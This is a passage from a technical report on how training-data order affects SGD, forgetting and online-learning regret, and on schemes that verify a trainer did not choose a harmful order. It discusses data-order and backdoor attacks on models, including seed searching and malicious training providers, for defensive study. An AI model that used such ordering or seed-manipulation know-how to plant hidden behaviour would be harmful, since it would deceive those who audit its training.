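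A much simpler trick is to reverse the order every second epoch. Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Permutation-Based SGD*, call this FlipFlop. Early examples lose influence by the end of an epoch, and reversing the order gives them the late positions next time. In the one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.05, repeating A, B leaves x at −0.026, while repeating A, B, B, A brings it within 0.0014 of the target at the end of each epoch. For quadratic problems with many more examples than epochs, FlipFlop improves the rate for a fixed order from 1/K² to 1/K³. A trainer who must accept somebody else's fixed order could therefore use FlipFlop to undo part of the damage, although the proof covers only quadratic problems.

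### Training for only a few epochs

These guarantees are weakest for large language models, where they are most needed, because these models often see most of their training data only about once. With one pass (K = 1), the 1/K² guarantee for an arbitrary order is 1, regardless of the number of examples.

The one-parameter network shows why. Suppose it trains for one epoch on 500 examples that pull x toward 1, followed by 500 that pull it toward −1, so the best value is 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, x ends at −0.99. With a rate of 0.001, x ends at −0.15 if it starts at 0, but any other start adds 37 percent of the starting value to that result. The trainer needs a high rate to remove the effect of the starting value and a low one to limit the effect of order, and can't have both in one epoch. If the order is random, the trainer can use the higher rate, and x typically ends within about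 0.06 of the best value.

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when there are fewer epochs than the condition number. They compared a fixed order with independent random draws and found three levels of damage:

- If the error on every example has the same curvature, a fixed order can leave about n times as much excess error.
- If the curvatures differ, the parameters can circle the lowest point without getting any closer to it. This can happen when the number of epochs is below about the square root of the condition number.
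- If the error on some examples curves downward in places, although the average is still a bowl, the excess error can grow exponentially as the number of epochs falls. With 1,000 examples and a condition number of 100, the factor in their formula is about 7 for 25 epochs and about 21,000 for 5. The starting distance from the lowest point sets a ceiling on this growth.

These results assume a constant learning rate, while the guarantee for independent draws allows it to vary, so the comparison is not quite even. Kim and colleagues also proved that some orders do better than independent draws in a few epochs. Finding such an order generally requires knowing the gradients at the solution in advance, so this isn't yet a practical method.

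Random reshuffling doesn't share the weakness of a fixed order, at least on convex problems. Earlier proofs covered only learning rates of about 1/(nL) or less, where L is the greatest curvature. With a million examples, that is about a million times smaller than the rates that other theorems allow for independent draws. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, removed this restriction. Constants aside, Liu's guarantee for learning rates up to 1/L is

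excess error ≤ D² / (ηnK) + ησ² × min(1, ηnL)

D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and σ² measures how strongly the examples disagree at the best parameters. The guarantee for independent draws is the same but lacks the last factor. That factor is at most 1, so the guarantee for reshuffling is at least as good after any number of epochs, including one. Liu also proved that neither guarantee can be improved by more than a constant factor.

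At ordinary learning rates, ηnL is far above 1 and the two guarantees are equal, so reshuffling has no proven advantage over independent draws in a short training run, but its guarantee is no worse. Liu's result applies to an average of the parameters over the whole run. *Large-Step Last-Iterate Convergence of Random-Reshuffling Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends it to the final parameters, which most trainers use, but requires a slightly lower learning rate and adds some logarithmic factors.

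### Why these theorems don't cover deep networks

The error of a deep network can have many low points, so theorems that assume a bowl-shaped error with a single lowest point don't apply. Lu and colleagues, among others, have proved results for smooth errors of any shape, but these guarantee only that the gradient eventually becomes small, which can also happen at a poor solution.

The theorems are also limited to error on the training data. A guarantee of low training error would not have ruled out the regrouping attack by Shumailov and colleagues, which left the CIFAR-100 networks accurate on their training photographs but not on new ones. It also would not rule out an order that makes a network unfair to one group of people while its overall error stays low.

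Even on convex problems, the theorems compare each method's performance on its own worst problem, so the method with the better guarantee can still do worse on a particular problem. Liu discusses such a problem, which Christopher De Sa constructed with four examples and three parameters. On it, drawing examples independently eventually reaches the exact minimum, while random reshuffling never does.

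The guarantees for reshuffling hold on average over all random orders. They offer little protection if an attacker picked the seed, so a trainer who relies on them needs a way to prove that the shuffle was random.

### Forgetting earlier tasks

A model that trains fully on one large block of data before seeing the next may lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out how severe this can be in a linear model. In their setup, each block is a task with many perfect solutions, and at least one setting of the parameters solves all the tasks. The model trains on each task until it has no error on it, then moves to the next.

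With two parameters, the perfect solutions of each task form a line, and all the lines cross at the joint solution. Training on a task moves the parameters to the nearest point on its line. This never takes them farther from the joint solution, whatever order the tasks come in.

But suppose there are 91 tasks, whose lines are at angles of 0, 1, 2, ..., 90 degrees. The parameters start on the first line, at a distance of 1 from the joint solution, and the error on a task is the squared distance to its line. If the tasks come in order of angle, each task after the first turns the parameters one degree around the joint solution but brings them only 0.015 percent closer to it. After the last task, the distance is still 0.986, and the average error over the 91 tasks is 0.49, compared with 0.50 before training. If the 90-degree task comes second instead, the parameters move straight to the joint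 solution, which solves all 91 tasks.

Evron and colleagues proved that a model's average error on the tasks it has already seen can approach the maximum possible as the number of tasks grows. In their construction, neighboring tasks are similar, and most tasks lie close to the first one and nearly at right angles to the last.

If the model cycles through the tasks repeatedly, forgetting shrinks to zero whatever order the cycle follows, although worst-case forgetting grows with the square of the number of tasks. A random order also helps, but the first results allowed tasks to recur, so it wasn't clear whether the randomness or the repetition was responsible. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) then proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that a random order is enough even if each task appears only once. Their bound on the average error after k tasks falls in proportion to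 1/k^(1/4) and doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

Amit Attia and colleagues have since improved the bound on the average error to 13/√k for k tasks, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for fewer than 169 tasks, and for 10,000 tasks it is 0.13. Random orders may do much better in practice. In the example with 91 lines, a random order would almost certainly bring the parameters extremely close to the joint solution.

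A reader might conclude from the 91 lines that a trainer should always choose the task most unlike what the model has just learned. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested this "greedy" rule, which picks the remaining task that would move the parameters farthest. Models learned faster with it than with a random order, on 50 artificial regression tasks and on 50 classification tasks made from CIFAR-100 photographs.

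However, Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections of tasks on which the greedy rule fails. If the rule can use each task only once, the average error at the end stays close to 1/8 or higher, however many tasks there are. Allowing repeats fixes this, as does switching to a random order once the steps become small. An attacker who controls only the order couldn't exploit the failure, because the rule chooses the order and the attacker would have to design the tasks. But a trainer who adopts the rule as a defense against bad orders loses a guarantee that random order provides for every collection of tasks.

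All these bounds assume that one setting of the parameters solves every task, so they don't apply to contradictory lessons, such as the two conventions in Chen's math experiment.

### Guarantees for every sequence

Online learning theory studies learners that make a prediction in each round and then find out how good it was. Many of its results limit the learner's regret on every possible sequence, including one an opponent chose. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

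Suppose a learner has two advisers and 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Adviser A is wrong on 5,000 of them and adviser B on the other 5,000. The learner always follows whichever adviser has made fewer mistakes so far, and follows A if they are tied. Someone who chooses the order of the questions can easily manipulate this learner. If the questions alternate between ones A gets wrong and ones B gets wrong, starting with A, the learner always follows the adviser who is about to be wrong and makes 10,000 mistakes. If all the questions A gets wrong come first, the learner makes 5,001.

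The Hedge algorithm avoids this by spreading its trust. It gives each adviser, or "expert", a weight proportional to

exp(−η × the expert's total loss so far)

and its loss in each round is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Here η controls how quickly it reacts. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and η suits the number of rounds T and the number of experts N, then in every order

total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + √(T × ln N / 2)

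With the two advisers, Hedge's total loss can't exceed about 5,059. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge loses at most about 107 more than the best expert, or roughly one percent of the number of rounds. The best expert's total is the same in any order, so these bounds limit the harm that a manipulator can do by reordering the rounds alone.

The proof gives an even tighter limit. Define

M = −(1/η) × ln(average over the experts of exp(−η × total loss))

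M depends only on the experts' totals, so it is the same in every order. In each round, Hedge's loss exceeds the increase in M by between 0 and η/8. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so Hedge's total loss lies between M and M + 54, and reordering can change that loss by at most 54. The rest of the 107 comes from the gap between M and the best expert's total, which is also at most 54. Hedge's final weights also depend only on the totals, so reordering doesn't change them.

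The guarantee requires that an expert's loss on a question doesn't depend on when the question arrives. If the experts are also learning, a manipulator may be able to make all of them worse through the order of questions, and a learner that stays close to the best expert could still do badly.

Low regret also doesn't prevent forgetting. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues prove a regret bound for gradient descent that holds for any sequence of tasks with a joint solution. In the example with 91 lines, the bound guarantees that the model's errors on each new task, measured just before training on it, add up to at most 1. They add up to only 0.027 when the tasks come in order of angle, because each new line is so close to the previous one. Yet after training in this order, the model is almost no better than it was before. Regret bounds protect a learner whose predictions count while it is learning,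 such as a forecaster, but not a network that people will use only after training.

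## How can a trainer show that the data order was not chosen to do harm?

To rely on the guarantees for random reshuffling, a trainer has to stop outsiders from tampering with the shuffle, which a good random number generator can do. It is harder to get other people to trust the finished model, because they may suspect the trainer of choosing the order. A good generator doesn't rule this out, since the trainer could generate many orders and pick one without anyone else being able to tell.

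### Protecting the shuffle from outsiders

A pseudorandom number generator calculates random-looking numbers from a seed. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can predict the order of the data. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how popular software packages choose their seeds. PyTorch and TensorFlow usually take them from the operating system, which collects unpredictable physical data such as the timing of key presses. But PyTorch uses the system time on 32-bit Windows, Keras starts from the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and JAX requires the user to supply a seed.

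A seed based on the clock is easy to guess. If the clock counts in microseconds, someone who knows a program's start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try. Prabhu and colleagues describe this weakness in software that adds noise to protect private data, where knowing the seed lets an attacker remove the noise. Predicting a data order does less harm, because the attacker still has to change it. To do that, the attacker can set the seed or trick the trainer into installing a compromised random number generator.

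Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to prevent this and tested it on PyTorch. It scans the source code for every function that uses random numbers. In static mode, it supplies a generator seeded by the operating system wherever the program doesn't specify one. In dynamic mode, it tests sequences of 100 random numbers while the program runs and warns if they deviate too far from the expected distribution. One epoch of training a small image classifier took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. A slower kind of training, which adds noise for privacy, took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 in dynamic mode. Testing only every tenth sequence, in the background, cut this to 108 seconds.

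Static mode would apparently override a harmful seed set for the whole program, but perhaps not a generator passed directly to the shuffle. To repeat the run, the trainer would also have to record the new seed. Prabhu and colleagues tested RNGGuard against a sabotaged function for setting a network's starting parameters, not against a sabotaged data order.

Statistical tests can detect a broken or crudely altered generator, for example by checking whether zeros and ones are about equally common in its output. But they can't detect a seed that somebody chose for its effects, because a good generator's output looks random for almost any seed. Dahiya and colleagues also passed the NIST tests with a manipulated generator that changed only one bit in every 64. They describe another generator that the US National Security Agency pushed into an official standard. A widely used security library made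 it the default, even though researchers had already warned that it might contain a backdoor.

### Deriving the order from the data

A secret seed from the operating system proves nothing to anyone else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a seed that others can recalculate. Their main aim was to stop trainers from lying about which data they used. The method relies on a cryptographic hash, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can predict it without doing the calculation. The scheme has five steps:

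1. The trainer hashes every training example.
2. The trainer joins these hashes end to end, adds a 32-bit number of their own choice, and hashes the result. This gives the seed.
3. Public generators turn the seed into the network's starting parameters and the order of the data.
4. The trainer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at least twice per epoch.
5. A verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recalculates the order, and tests whether the checkpoints fit it.

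The number in step 2 lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with different seeds.

Step 5 works because language models temporarily remember the text they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

A trainer may claim to have used certain examples in a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. If the claim is true, the model's memorization of those examples should rise sharply from the first checkpoint to the second. The verifier samples some of them and counts how many rose by more than the median for the whole training set. If the trainer used other data instead, each sampled example has about a 50 percent chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 exceed it is about 0.2 percent. The verifier can also pool the results from all segments.

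Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 corrections. On average, the model had memorized each segment's data most strongly at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a different random order. The effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Some trace of the order survives in finished models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) reports detecting it in most of more than 40 models that developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another family of language models.

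The new tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. The verifier samples 1 percent of the examples and needs four error measurements for each: two for the segment's own examples, before and after, and one each for unseen examples and for other training examples. Measuring an error takes about a third as much computation as training on the example, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. This doesn't include the computation needed to retrain any segments that look suspicious.

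### What the scheme leaves open

The memorization test shows which segment an example was in, but not its position within the segment. In the GPT-2 run, a trainer could have sorted the examples within each segment by difficulty, as in the regrouping attack on image classifiers, and probably still passed. To detect this, the verifier has to retrain the segment in the declared order and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues recommend this only for suspicious segments and a few random ones. It would make sense to always include the last segment too, since late examples can have the most influence. With 18 segments, retraining the last one would repeat about 5.6 percent of the original training.

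A trainer can also try many seeds and keep the most convenient one. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. The estimates that follow are this report's own, not those of Choi and colleagues. Suppose the trainer wants three particular documents to fall in the last 1 percent of training. Any one seed has a 0.01³ chance of doing this, or one in a million, so about 4,300 seeds would work. Finding one takes about a million attempts, but each attempt only requires calculating an order, not training a network. For four documents, about 43 seeds would work, and for five, probably none would.

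The two gaps are worse together. If the verifier doesn't retrain the last segment, the trainer can move the three documents to the very end by hand as long as they fall somewhere in that segment, which has a probability of one in 5,832.

A seed search gives much less control over large numbers of examples. If half of a big dataset has some property, the last 1,000 examples will typically include 500 with that property, give or take 16. The best of 4.3 billion seeds would raise this to about 600.

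The limit of 4.3 billion seeds is also easy to get around. Because the seed depends on the data, a trainer can get another 4.3 billion to try by adding a space to one document, or by listing the examples in a different sequence before joining their hashes. This helps a trainer who searches for a seed before training, but not one who wants to lie about the data afterwards, because the new order won't match the old checkpoints.

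The scheme doesn't cover online or reinforcement learning, because new data arrive or the model generates them during training, so the trainer can't hash the complete dataset at the start. Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrive in large blocks by using a new seed for each, but the seeds randomize only the order within a block. A trainer who decides what goes into the last block can therefore fill it with biased examples and still prove that every block was properly shuffled. A trainer who uses a curriculum can't cite random ordering as evidence that they meant no harm, because they chose the order deliberately, but they can publish the sorting rule for others to judge.

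### Randomness that nobody can choose in advance

The remedy for seed searching is a random number that doesn't exist until the trainer has fixed the data. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes several precedents. For example, election auditors fix the list of ballots before they draw the random number that selects a sample. A trainer could similarly publish a hash of the data and code, name a future time, and later calculate

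seed = hash(published hash, public random number released at that time)

One possible source of public random numbers is NIST's randomness beacon, which releases 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). The scheme by Choi and colleagues would need only a small change to use the public number instead of one the trainer chooses. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) similarly derives the order of batches from the previous block of a blockchain, a shared public record, so a trainer can't prepare a run in advance.

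Everyone then has to trust the source of the random number. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) warns that the owner of a beacon, or anyone who breaks into it, could influence or predict its numbers. Combining several sources reduces this risk, because the result is random if at least one source is random and no other source's operator can choose a number after seeing the random one.

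A trainer could still publish ten hashes, receive ten seeds and use only the seed that suits them best. Outsiders therefore need a permanent public list of every hash, including those the trainer abandoned. A trainer may restart for innocent reasons, such as a crashed computer or a programming mistake, but ten entries mean the trainer had at most ten orders to choose from instead of billions. The published hash should also cover the batch size, the learning rate and the stopping point, because a trainer who had seen the order could otherwise influence the outcome by deciding when to stop.

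### Repeating parts of the training

A random seed gives no protection if the trainer ignores the order it produces. Repeating parts of the training is a more exact check than testing memorization. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), a customer rents computers from several providers that don't cooperate with one another. One provider does all the training in short stretches. The customer asks the others to repeat some of these stretches from the same starting point and compares how the resulting models behave. In a test with eight honest providers and eight malicious ones that each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6 percent of the malicious providers.

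If an attacker needs only one stretch of training, the chance of catching them equals the share of training that the customer repeats. In one experiment, which had 45 stretches, having two extra providers each repeat the same five would catch such an attacker about 11 percent of the time and add 22 percent to the training.

This method isn't designed to check order, because each provider uses its own seed and so honest results vary. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor made by reordering clean examples would still stand out, but they don't list such an attack among those they tested. A milder harmful order might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

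If everyone has to follow the same published order, honest results differ much less. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model's owner publishes the data, seeds and order, then hires a provider to do the training. The provider commits to a set of checkpoints before a public random number determines which stretches of the training a committee will repeat. The committee allows for small differences between computers, which Su and colleagues measure in advance. The method requires most of the committee to be honest. It detected every attack Su and colleagues tried, including skipped data and altered inputs, but they didn't try reordering.

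In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record the order in more detail. For every correction, their software adds an entry to a signed log that includes a hash of the batch, and it repeats about 1 percent of the corrections. A verifier could compare this log, batch by batch, with the order that a public seed gives. The log also reveals undeclared extra data, which the memorization test misses because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. However, the security of the practical version depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's own computers, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy or alter. *PoTS* (2025) takes a simpler approach, in which an auditor repeats single corrections on the same batches during training.

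All these methods check whether the trainer followed a declared procedure. If the declared order is harmful, repeating it reproduces the harm. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own system, which keeps a public record of every training plan that a scientist submits for checking but doesn't verify how the scientist arrived at the plan. Someone who privately tried a thousand seeds could submit only the last one. Repetition must therefore be combined with a seed that nobody could have known in advance.

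| Method | What the verifier examines | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Memorization of 1% of the examples | 1.3% of training computation |
| Su and colleagues | 5% of stretches, repeated by a committee of five | 14.3% of training computation |
| Liu and Sharma | A log of all corrections, 1% of them repeated | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A few stretches, and a comparison with the verifier's own full run | 1.5 to 2.3 times one full training run |

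These figures come from very different models and don't all apply to the same party. The last is for networks with at most 500,000 parameters.

### Checking the order without revealing the data

A company may refuse to give a verifier its training data, parameters and code. The problem is even harder between rival governments. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers the possibility that such governments might verify each other's large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the training in a data center that both sides trust.

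A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the disclosure, because it convinces a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. But many such proofs don't cover the order of the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every correction used the committed data from proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score. Only the first kind can establish the order of the batches. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the public statement covers the model's architecture, its objective, its parameters and the text used to evaluate it, but not the order of its training data. Proofs of every correction are still very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per correction for a network with 10 million parameters, and many language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many.
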